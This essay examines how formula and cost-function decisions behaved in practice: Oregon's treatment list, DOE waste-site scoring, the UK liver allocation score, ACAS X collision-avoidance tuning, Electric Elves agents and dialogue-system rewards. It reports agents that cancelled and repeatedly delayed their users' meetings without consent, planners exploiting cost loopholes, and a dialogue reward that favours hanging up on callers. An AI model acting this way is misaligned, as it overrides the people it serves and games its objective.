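A public body that ranks options by a published formula is less free to ignore the result than a doctor is to ignore a program's advice, because people who dislike the result can check the arithmetic and people who like it can object if officials depart from it. Oregon ranked medical treatments this way, the US Department of Energy ranked possible sites for nuclear waste, and the UK ranks patients waiting for a liver transplant.

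### Oregon's list of treatments

Medicaid is the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview*, a 1989 law called for extending it to everyone in Oregon with an income up to the federal poverty line. To make this affordable, a commission would rank treatments, and the legislature would fund as much of the list as it could.

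The commission's first draft, in 1990, covered more than 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. It ranked them by

cost / (benefit × duration)

with the lowest figure at the top. Benefit was the expected improvement in a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and duration was the number of years it would last. A telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians supplied the quality-of-life ratings. Hadorn, in *Oregon Priority Setting Process*, cites the standard argument for dividing cost by benefit, which is that funding treatments in this order buys the most health for a fixed budget.

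David Hadorn, a physician, had published the most awkward entries in 1991. (Rounding explains why the ratings don't quite match the other columns.)

| Rank | Treatment | Benefit | Years | Cost | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 371 | Tooth capping | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | 117.6 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 117.8 |
| 376 | Splints for jaw joints | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | 122.2 |
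| 377 | Surgery for appendicitis | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 122.5 |

Oregon's commission ranked treatments by value for money, which put tooth caps next to surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the woman. For the price of one operation, the state could cap 105 teeth, and by the commission's figures either would produce about 34 years of healthy life. A legislature that funded the first 372 lines of the list would have paid for both. But the law had asked for a ranking by "comparative benefits", so people had good reason to read the list as a ranking of importance, and one operation does about 100 times as much good as one tooth cap. The commission abandoned the list.

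Hadorn blamed the formula. People feel they must rescue an identifiable person whose life is in danger, and few would let a woman die to cap 105 teeth, or even 10,500. But if a formula adds up benefits, capping enough teeth will always outweigh saving her life. On this view, the error in the list came from how the formula was specified, so better data could not fix it.

Tammy Tengs and other analysts attributed the anomalies to poor data on costs and outcomes, which would be a model error. Small changes in the data could have moved the entries a long way. If capping a tooth had cost $150, its rating would have been about 460, and it would have dropped far below the surgery. In 1993 the health economist Erik Nord offered another explanation, that the surveyors had asked the wrong question. A benefit of 0.08 implies that treating about 12 people's teeth is worth as much as keeping one person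 alive for the same length of time. The Oregonians in the survey had only rated conditions on a scale, and they might have given a much larger number if asked how many people's teeth they would treat rather than save one life.

All three explanations could be partly right, but with 1,600 entries, correcting the data would probably have removed some anomalies and created others. Dividing by cost lets any sufficiently cheap treatment outrank an expensive one that saves lives, so a careful reader could have predicted anomalies without running the formula. Predicting that tooth capping would rank next to ectopic pregnancy, however, required the cost data.

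The commission then sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, and cost no longer directly affected the order. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries, from bacterial pneumonia at the top to babies born without brains at the bottom. In August 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rejected the plan, mainly because, according to HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), it would have discriminated against disabled people. Oregon dropped the survey ratings and won approval in March 1993.

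Oregon's later formula multiplies a weight for the category of care by the sum of five impact scores, then by effectiveness and by need, and uses cost only to break ties. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, the commission adjusted fewer than 5% of the entries by hand under this formula, compared with over 70% under the previous method. A reader who correctly applied the previous published method would therefore have got the wrong position for most treatments on that list.

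### Five sites for nuclear waste

In 1986 the US Department of Energy (DOE) had to choose three of five sites to study in detail for the country's first underground repository for nuclear waste. Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the cost of sinking exploratory shafts and testing the rock at up to $1 billion per site.

The DOE's utility function gave each site one score for the period after the repository closed and another for the period before, then combined them in a weighted sum. The first depended on how much radioactivity might escape over as long as 100,000 years. The second covered deaths among workers and the public, damage to the environment and to local communities, and cost. The sites came out in this order:

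| Rank | Site | Rock | Shortlisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | Yes |
| 2 | Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | No |
| 3 | Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | Yes |
| 4 | Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | No |
| 5 | Hanford, Washington | Basalt | Yes |

A reader who knew the weights and the rough range of each attribute could have predicted Hanford's low score fairly easily, without scoring any of the sites. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a critique of the DOE's work, found that construction cost drove the results, and Hanford was the most expensive site. Suppose two sites differ by $3 billion in cost and by 20 expected deaths. Even if the utility function treats each death as equivalent to $10 million, the difference in deaths counts for only $200 million, so the cheaper site ranks higher even if it has more expected deaths.

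DOE's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization* (1986) warned that no formal analysis can account for every important factor in a decision as complex as shortlisting sites. It added that the three best sites might not make the best combination, because a set has properties that a single site lacks, such as a variety of rock types.

Choosing sites in different kinds of rock can greatly reduce the chance that all of them fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that salt turns out to be unsuitable for storing waste. If all three shortlisted sites are in salt, the chance that all three fail is at least 20%. If they are in three different rocks, and each has a 30% chance of failing independently of the others, that chance is only 2.7%. The second set is safer, although each of its sites may look worse on its own.

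Only one of the five sites, Hanford, was in basalt, and only one was in tuff. Because the DOE wanted three kinds of rock, Hanford was certain to make the list, however badly it scored. Someone who had read the department's guidelines on rock types could have predicted this from the map, without the utility function. But the wish for variety doesn't explain why the DOE preferred Deaf Smith County to Richton Dome, which was also in salt and had scored higher.

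If the DOE meant its utility function to settle the whole decision, leaving out variety was a specification error, similar to people failing to list some of their objectives in interviews. A program that picked the three highest-scoring sites would have returned Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith County. But the DOE had said that it would consider other things too, so the function could accurately describe its views about individual sites and still predict its choice poorly. In December 1987 Congress ordered the DOE to study only Yucca Mountain, which made the shortlist irrelevant.

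### The Transplant Benefit Score

Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, has used a formula to offer many donated livers to named patients. Before that, transplant centers mostly chose among their own patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list.

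NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver National Offering Scheme for DBD Adult Donor Livers*, written before the launch, states the principle as the difference between a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer and their expected survival on the waiting list. Someone who read only that would expect the scheme to favor the young, who have more years to gain. But a technical paper by NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as

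score = five-year survival with this liver − five-year survival on the list

where survival is the expected number of days alive during the next five years. Anything that happens after five years counts for nothing.

The table shows the effect of this limit on two invented patients, both with exactly known lifespans.

| Years | Older patient | Younger patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival without a transplant | 1 | 3 |
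| Survival with a transplant | 12 | 35 |
| Lifetime gain | 11 | 32 |
| Gain within 5 years | 4 | 2 |
| Gain within 10 years | 9 | 7 |
| Gain within 20 years | 11 | 17 |

The younger patient would gain almost three times as much from the liver, but the older patient gets it. In this example, the younger patient would move ahead only if the five-year window were extended beyond 14 years.

Researchers in Edinburgh found a similar pattern when they applied the score's models to the records of 1,808 patients, supplemented with simulated data. They published these medians in 2024:

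| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Predicted survival is capped at about 1,826 days (five years), so the two groups have almost the same predicted survival after a transplant. Nearly all of the difference in their scores therefore comes from predicted survival without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, although its designers had justified it as a way to account for the benefit of transplantation. They report that the designers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available.

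The cap is a specification error if the aim is to maximize years of life. There may also be a model error. The two age groups had equally severe disease by the usual scale, yet the models predicted that the younger patients would survive three times as long without a transplant. If that prediction is correct, older patients need livers more urgently. The Edinburgh researchers suspected that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data had made the predictions less accurate.

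The models' predictions were wrong for patients with liver cancer, a problem that Attia, Rowe and colleagues highlighted in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023). According to Narayanan and colleagues, the program predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. For about three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022.

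The effect of the cap follows from the definition, and PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, pointed it out three years before the scheme began. Walmsley (2015) wrote for the charity in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* that the cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" because it ignores most of the years they stand to gain. Walmsley had also seen simulations in which fewer young people received livers, so this wasn't a prediction from the formula alone, but the argument about the cap doesn't depend on them. The cancer problem was much harder to spot because the program used separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each could look reasonable on its own. To find the fault, somebody had to enter the same patient twice, once with cancer and once without.

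In 2023 a liver specialist told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over the previous three financial years, and 285 more through other routes. Young patients can therefore get a liver through the score, but these figures don't show that they have an equal chance. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, citing the BBC, reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

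Fairness can also be judged by death rates on the waiting list. These became similar across age groups after the scheme began, which its defenders can reasonably count as a success. The evidence on total deaths is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined. Before the scheme, the figure was 10% to 11%.

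In April 2025, seven patient organizations responded to an official review of the scheme. They jointly asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the weight on age, count years of life beyond the cap and include quality of life in the decision (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They also called for peer review of the formula, because the weights on its variables were unclear. The review's draft report that September went further on age, recommending that a new scheme not use it as an unadjusted variable. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the report also recommended a simpler score based on need, a calculator for patients and doctors, and a way to appeal.

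The review was complete by December 2025. That month, Manas (2025) wrote in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, a coauthor of the 2023 letter about cancer patients, would be one of two people leading the changes. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. Switching to a score based on need may change less than it seems to, because the present score already mostly measures need. Removing age from the score could matter more. It would raise younger patients' priority, but if older patients do die sooner at the same level of disease, more of them would die waiting.

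## What did deployed MDP planners do with hand-set costs?

Oregon's formula scored each treatment once, but an agent that plans with a Markov decision process (MDP) adds up costs over a sequence of choices. A cost that looks reasonable for one step can therefore produce odd behavior over twenty. Detailed records of this exist for two planners with hand-set costs. ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Electric Elves was a team of software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group in 2000.

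### From rules to costs

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects the paths of two aircraft in straight lines, then applies many rules to decide what to tell the pilots. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the rules don't anticipate everything pilots do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller. Reversing the advice to the first crew would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it.

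Repairing such faults is slow because the rules affect one another. Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes, yet it took nearly six years to develop and validate. In *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) complained that nobody remembered why some of the rules were there. They proposed that engineers instead write a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, plus a cost function, and let a computer work out the best advice for every situation. This would make the system's goals easier to read, but they warned that engineers might not be able to understand the resulting logic directly and would have to rely on the soundness of the method that produced it.

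This proposal became ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, appeared in 2018 and were revised in 2023. But *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* (Stroeve, 2025) reports that commercial airliners were still using TCAS. The evidence about how ACAS X behaves therefore comes mainly from simulations.

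### How the costs become a lookup table

The cost function has only a few kinds of term:

| Event | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Near collision (within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) | Very large cost |
| Alert: telling the pilots to do something when no advisory is active | Small cost |
| Strengthening: raising the required rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | Cost |
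| Reversal: changing a climb to a descent, or the other way round | Cost |
| Ending an alert | Small reward |

The planner's choices depend on the relative sizes of these costs. If a near collision costs 1,000 and a reversal costs 30 (invented figures), a reversal is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 3 percentage points.

The computer finds the best advisories by dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation by working backward. It starts at the moment the two aircraft pass each other, when the costs are known. A near collision has its full cost and a miss has no cost. The computer then moves back one second at a time, applying the equation to every advisory in every state and storing the results.

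*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (von Essen and Giannakopoulou, 2014) describes an early version of the system that covered the last 40 seconds before the aircraft pass. It had 21 possible height differences, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft, and 13 combinations of the last advisory and the pilot's response to it. Counting each of the 40 seconds separately, that makes 4,815,720 states. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the optimization took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second, looks up the entries for the states they might be in, and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

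A small example shows how looking ahead affects the advice. Suppose another aircraft is approaching at the same height, and the system can act now and again in ten seconds. By then, the other aircraft will have drifted up or down, with equal probability. An alert costs 10, and the other costs are as above. The chance of a near collision is 1% with an advisory in the right direction now, 2% with one later, 5% with no advisory, and 20% if the system keeps to an advisory in the wrong direction.

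| Situation at the second chance | Best action | Expected further cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advisory so far | Advise moving away from the other aircraft | 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 30 |
| The first advisory was right | Keep it | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 |
| The first advisory was wrong | Reverse it | 30 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 50 |

Giving an advisory now has an expected cost of 10 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 50, or 40. Waiting has an expected cost of 30, so the system waits. If the reversal cost were 5 instead of 30, the expected cost of advising now would be only 27.5, and the system would pick a direction now and reverse it half the time. The reversal cost therefore affects when the system issues the first advisory, as well as what happens afterward.

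ACAS X does delay some alerts in this way. Kochenderfer and colleagues plotted the best advisory for each height and time in a simplified version, and found a notch where the system waits because the aircraft are at nearly the same height. This surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay. The delay was welcome, though, because it avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advice that the system would later have to reverse.

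The same plot showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because the model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. Under that assumption, a later alert couldn't help. When the developers allowed for faster responses, the system also issued later alerts, though the costs hadn't changed.

### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the developers produced nine versions of the table in fifteen months. They tested each version on millions of simulated encounters based on US radar data and on more than 100,000 recorded encounters near busy airports. ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. When it didn't, the developers looked for the cost responsible, changed it and computed a new table.

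All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS, but the early ones gave advice that pilots would have found hard to accept. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. It also issued 54% more altitude crossings, in which an aircraft passes through the other's altitude. Pilots are reluctant to climb toward an aircraft above them, even when this is safest. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of them were orders to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off.

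The table shows what the developers changed, and how the final version compared with TCAS.

| Fault in an early version | Change | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal | 65% fewer reversals |
| Several reversals in one encounter | Infinite cost for every reversal after the first | 98% fewer complex alert sequences |
| Too many disruptive climbs and descents | Higher cost for alerts, and a new cost that grows with the gap between the advised and the current vertical speed | 28% fewer |
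| Too many altitude crossings | Further tuning to favor crossings only where the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |

The final version also reduced the risk of a near collision by 59% compared with TCAS, and issued 59% fewer alerts. (These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text sometimes gives others, such as 50% for alerts and 68% for reversals.) The reduction in alerts is probably overstated, because the recordings were of encounters in which TCAS had alerted, and so provided little evidence about encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted.

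ACAS X did worse than TCAS on one measure, strengthening its advisories 6% more often. This follows from the new cost on large changes in vertical speed, which favors starting with a gentle instruction and demanding more only if the aircraft keep getting closer. TCAS tends to start with a stronger instruction and weaken it later. In the recorded encounters, it weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

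The faults had different causes. Leaving out the disruption an advisory causes was a specification error. A pilot reading the list of costs could have pointed out that an order to climb is worse than an order to level off. The excess reversals look more like an unforeseen optimum. The designers knew that pilots dislike reversals and had included a cost for them, but they had no obvious way to tell it was too small without running the system.

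A third fault came from the model used to compute the table, which did not include approaches to parallel runways, where two aircraft fly close together on purpose. In an evaluation published a year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS during these approaches, an increase of over a third. The developers responded by computing a separate table for parallel runways.

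Some of the repairs made the costs harder to interpret as statements of value. Taken literally, an infinite cost for a second reversal means that it would be worse than any number of collisions, which nobody believes. The entry is a rule against second reversals, and it applies even when a second reversal would prevent a collision. Gorry had similarly set the utilities in his kidney program to whatever values led it to the right conclusion. The final costs of ACAS X produced behavior closer to what its designers wanted, but anyone who read them as a record of what the designers cared about would be misled.

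### Loopholes and a finer grid

Simulations can miss rare events, so Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking, which calculates an event's probability from the model instead of counting how often the event occurs in sample runs. They had access only to a 2011 version of ACAS X, whose designers had chosen the costs by intuition.

They found that when a collision was imminent and the aircraft were at almost the same height, the system sometimes gave no advisory at all. They call this an artifact of the costs. Presumably an alert that late would have done too little good to justify its cost, but a pilot might take the silence to mean there was no danger. Even from the worst starting position in the model, the chance of getting into such a situation was only 0.3%.

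Another oddity was the split advisory, where the system gives an alert, cancels it, and then gives a new one. In one case, a climb advisory lasted two seconds, and a second after it ended the system told the pilot to descend. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou suggest that the costs may have encouraged this. Changing directly from a climb to a descent counts as a reversal, which has a cost of 30. Canceling the climb first earns a reward of 1, and the descent then counts as a new alert with a cost of 10, so the total is only 9 even though the pilot still gets contradictory orders.

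If this explanation is right, raising the cost of a reversal would increase the benefit of using the loophole. The later versions that Holland and colleagues tested had a higher reversal cost but produced far fewer complicated alert sequences than TCAS, so either the developers closed the loophole or using it seldom lowered the expected cost.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also recomputed the table on a finer grid, with more possible heights and vertical speeds and the same costs. They expected the more accurate calculation to make the system safer, but near collisions became significantly more likely and alerts became rarer. The new table was better by the stated costs, because fewer alerts lowered the total cost by more than the extra collision risk raised it. Calculation errors on the coarse grid had made the system more cautious than its costs required.

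The same costs gave a different balance between safety and disruption depending on how exactly the computer solved the problem, and the less exact solution was safer. This makes it hard to predict behavior from the cost function alone. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou recommend starting from the desired behavior instead. Experts state acceptable rates of near collisions, alerts and reversals, and an algorithm searches for costs that achieve them on the grid the system will use. With this method they found a finer table that lowered the chance of a near collision by about 17% in simulation, while giving about as many alerts as the original.

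The biggest source of danger in the model was that the pilot might not obey immediately. From the worst starting position, the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 1,400. If the pilot always obeyed immediately, the highest probability was about 1 in 43 million.

Formal proofs of safety also depend on what the pilot does. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a theorem about ACAS X that aircraft will not collide if they start in a safe position and every new advisory passes a geometric test. The proofs assume, among other things, a given reaction time for the pilot. The theorem does not use the costs, so it would also apply to a system with quite different costs if its advisories passed the test.

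Other researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the table, because a network needs less storage. Such a network could depart from the stated costs even if the table it copied were perfect. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the tools for checking these networks work with straight-edged regions, but the regions that matter here are curved, which severely limits what the tools can verify.

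### What outsiders can read and test

The published standard for ACAS Xa describes 362 algorithms over 489 pages. But Stroeve, a researcher at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), points out that it omits the decision model and reward function that produced the system's tables. Manufacturers get the tables, 80 megabytes of numbers, from the standards organization RTCA, and can build and run the system without seeing the costs behind it. The utility function is therefore explicit to the people who developed ACAS X, but not to someone who has only the standard.

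Even the full reward function would not be enough to predict the advice, because the system adds costs and rules during flight, such as a ban on ordering a descent near the ground. It also coordinates its advice with the other aircraft so that the two don't both climb.

Stroeve simulated ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which also guides remote pilots to stay well clear of other traffic. In one simulation, two aircraft flew at the same speed on courses that crossed at 45 degrees. One remote pilot followed the guidance strictly and turned away, then turned back toward the planned course as soon as the guidance allowed, which brought the other aircraft too close again. The aircraft never passed each other. Computer scientists call this livelock, where both sides keep moving but neither makes progress. When both pilots followed the guidance, the aircraft kept pushing each other away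 from their destinations. In another run, one aircraft was faster and got past, but it flew an extra 10.6 kilometers.

It is hard to say whether the costs caused this behavior. ACAS Xu computes its vertical and horizontal advice separately, because the combined problem was too large to solve. Its guidance for staying clear comes from an approximate method that doesn't guarantee the best answer, and the two aircraft don't coordinate that guidance. Stroeve adds that the simulated pilots contributed by habitually turning back toward their course. The aircraft avoided each other, so a test that counted only near collisions would not have detected anything wrong.

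Separate simulations suggest that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to their own tests. Altimeters are slightly inaccurate. Analysts usually allow for this by simulating an encounter without errors, then adding an error to the final distance between the aircraft. Stroeve instead included the errors from the start, so that they could change the system's advice. The table shows how much this raised the estimated probability of a near collision.

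| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The older test overestimated how well both systems performed, but more so for ACAS Xa. This may be because the developers had adjusted its reward function until the system did well on tests that used the older method. This resembles the optimizer's curse, since the developers were choosing among sets of costs by their test results. Stroeve thinks that rules offer some protection against this because experts can judge whether a rule makes sense.

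ACAS Xa nevertheless did considerably better than TCAS in encounters with turns or changes in vertical speed when the simulations left out sensor errors and assumed standard pilot responses. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) found that pilots who don't respond add much more risk than the choice between the two systems does. A slow response can be even worse than none. In one of the 2025 simulations, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored ACAS Xa, but came dangerously close when that pilot obeyed late, because the system had meanwhile changed its advice to both crews.

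### Electric Elves

Electric Elves had less at stake, but its agents made decisions for real people every day. About ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used it from June to December 2000. Each had an agent called Friday that tracked its user's location, ordered lunch, volunteered its user for presentations, and delayed meetings when its user was running late. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains in full how Friday made these decisions.

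The project is best known for its early failures. One Friday agent canceled Tambe's meeting with the division director. Another canceled the group's weekly research meeting because Pynadath hadn't responded to it in time. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

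These agents had no utility function. They followed decision trees that a standard program had learned from examples of what their users preferred. One tree recommended an action and another said whether to ask the user first. If a user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday went ahead on its own. It produced the 50 delays by correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each five-minute delay may well have been reasonable, but the rule didn't account for how much the next one would annoy everybody else.

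Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with MDPs whose rewards they set by hand. For each meeting, Friday could ask its user, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether its user would attend. Its reward had five parts:

| Part of the reward | What it depends on |
| --- | --- |
| Value of an answer from the user | How good the user's decision is likely to be |
| Cost of rescheduling | The number of people attending, the length of the delay and the time left before the meeting; infinite from the fourth rescheduling |
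| Cost of making people wait | How late the user is likely to be |
| Value of the meeting | One amount if it takes place, and a further amount if the user attends |
| Cost of asking the user | The device, with a phone message costing more than a dialog box on the user's screen |

The infinite cost made 50 delays impossible, serving the same purpose as the one in ACAS X. The finite costs let Friday calculate that one long delay was better than a series of short ones. Because wrongly canceling a meeting had a high cost, Friday would ask its user before canceling, or delay the meeting to give the user more time to answer.

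The new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months and never repeated the earlier disasters. About half of most users' meetings were delayed or canceled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Many of the remaining difficulties seem to have come from limits on what Friday could observe rather than from its reward. It had to infer from a user's location whether they were on their way to a meeting, and it often had little information about their intentions. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday posted their locations on a web page. The reward didn't cover this, and Friday wasn't choosing whether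 to post them, so changing the weights could not have helped. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons.

Scerri and colleagues also came close to testing whether people could predict the agents' behavior. They built a much simpler model, which ignored users' movements, used it to calculate the best plan for six combinations of meeting and location, and compared these plans with the full MDP's. The simple model almost always predicted the main pattern, in which the agent asked the user and then decided alone if no answer came. But in four of the six cases, Friday first delayed the meeting twice to gain time, which the simple model did not predict. The other people at the meeting might notice those two delays more than any other part of the plan.

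When experiments raised the cost of rescheduling, Friday at first asked its user in more situations and then in fewer. If that cost is low, a mistake does little harm and Friday can decide alone. If it is very high, Friday can confidently refuse to reschedule. It needs the user's help only when the cost is in between. Raising the cost of making people wait had a similar effect, but in that case Friday asked less at very high costs because it couldn't risk a slow reply. Knowing only that one of these costs had gone up was therefore not enough to predict whether Friday would ask more or less often.

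The group used weights in ranges where small changes had little effect on the behavior. Outside those ranges, small changes sometimes had large effects, especially changes to the value of holding the meeting without the user.

Scerri and colleagues let users state constraints, because users could not be expected to express their wishes as rewards and probabilities. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act without asking when they were in their offices at meeting time, because they knew they would always answer. Such constraints are easy to understand and their direct effects are easy to predict, although they can also change what the agent does earlier. Ten constraints, combined from all the users, ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the MDP but still left Friday with many decisions to make.

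One of the planners turned out to be unnecessary. The group held auctions to decide who would give each research presentation, and an MDP chose when to close the bidding. The meetings were alike and bids arrived in much the same pattern, so the best plan hardly varied. Scerri and colleagues replaced the MDP with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader to choose a presenter and picked one automatically if the leader didn't. When run on the records of three past auctions, the two programs closed the bidding within hours of each other.

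## Did hand-set rewards produce the conversations that dialogue designers wanted?

Friday had to decide when a question was worth interrupting its user for. A telephone system that sells tickets or finds restaurants faces a similar decision after almost every sentence, because it may have misheard. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reported that speech recognizers still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in cars and public spaces. Companies usually wrote the dialogue manager, the component that chooses what to say next, as a flow chart. In the late 1990s, researchers began to write down a reward instead and let a program work out what to say.

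### How a conversation becomes a POMDP

In the MDP version, the state records which details the caller has given, how confident the recognizer was about each, and how often the system has asked. The actions are what the system can say or do, such as asking for a city, confirming it or putting a call through. The transition probabilities describe how callers tend to respond. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) describes the usual reward as a small penalty for each turn and, at the end, a large bonus for success or a large penalty for failure.

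But the system can't observe what the caller wants, so many researchers moved to POMDPs. Suppose a caller says "Boston", and the recognizer's output makes Austin 60% likely and Boston 40%. The system asks again, and the second answer on its own favors Boston by three to one. Combining the two gives odds of 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, so Boston is now twice as likely as Austin. A flow chart that kept only its first guess would need a separate routine to find and undo the mistake.

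Even a moderately large system can have more than 10 billion states, according to Young and colleagues, so working dialogue managers have to approximate the calculation.

### When to confirm

Suppose success earns 20, failure earns nothing and each turn costs 1. The system has understood a request with confidence p. It can act on the request immediately, or it can first ask, "Did you say Boston?" Confirming costs one turn and reveals any mistake, and correcting a mistake costs one more turn. Leaving out the turns that both options share, the expected scores are

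act now: 20p

confirm first: 20 − 1 − (1 − p) = 18 + p

The system should act without confirming only if 19p is greater than 18, so its confidence p must be above 18/19, or about 0.95. If success earns 5 instead, the comparison is between 5p and 3 + p, and the threshold falls to 0.75. In general, if the reward for success exceeds the reward for failure by D, the threshold is (D − 2)/(D − 1).

| Success | Failure | Confidence needed to skip confirming |
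| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 20 | −20 | 0.97 |

Suppose the correct rewards are 20 and 0, but a designer enters 5 and 0, and the system's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average score falls by only 2%, as the flat maximum would suggest, but the share of requests that end in failure rises from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 32. Callers would notice the extra failures, but a designer who looked only at the average score might not.

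The agent's beliefs can cause the same fault. If the recognizer reports a confidence of 0.96 for sentences that it gets right only 85% of the time, the system will act on them without confirming, even with the correct reward. A designer could hide the problem by entering −20 for failure, which raises the threshold for acting without confirming to 0.97. The conversations would improve, but the reward would overstate how bad a failure is.

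### A system that may hang up

Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert published one of the first MDP dialogue managers in 2000. In their simplest example, a system has to get a day and a month from a caller. It receives a penalty for each turn, each wrong value and each missing value. It can ask for the whole date in one question, ask for the month and the day separately, or say goodbye immediately.

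Suppose the reward function subtracts 1 point for each turn, 5 for each wrong value and 2 for each missing value (invented figures). On a clear line, the recognizer gets 10% of values wrong after the single question and 4% after separate ones. These error rates rise to 30% and 10% on an average line, and to 45% and 30% on a bad one.

| Strategy | Clear line | Average line | Bad line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
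| One question | 3.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Two questions | 3.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Goodbye | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the phone line is bad, the system incurs the smallest penalty by hanging up on the caller. This could surprise a designer even if each penalty is defensible on its own. For example, getting the date wrong may well be worse than getting no date.

Levin and colleagues also trained a system for air travel inquiries on a simulated caller. The system learned a strategy similar to those that several research groups had designed by hand, which is encouraging, though the result comes from a simulation.

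### NJFun

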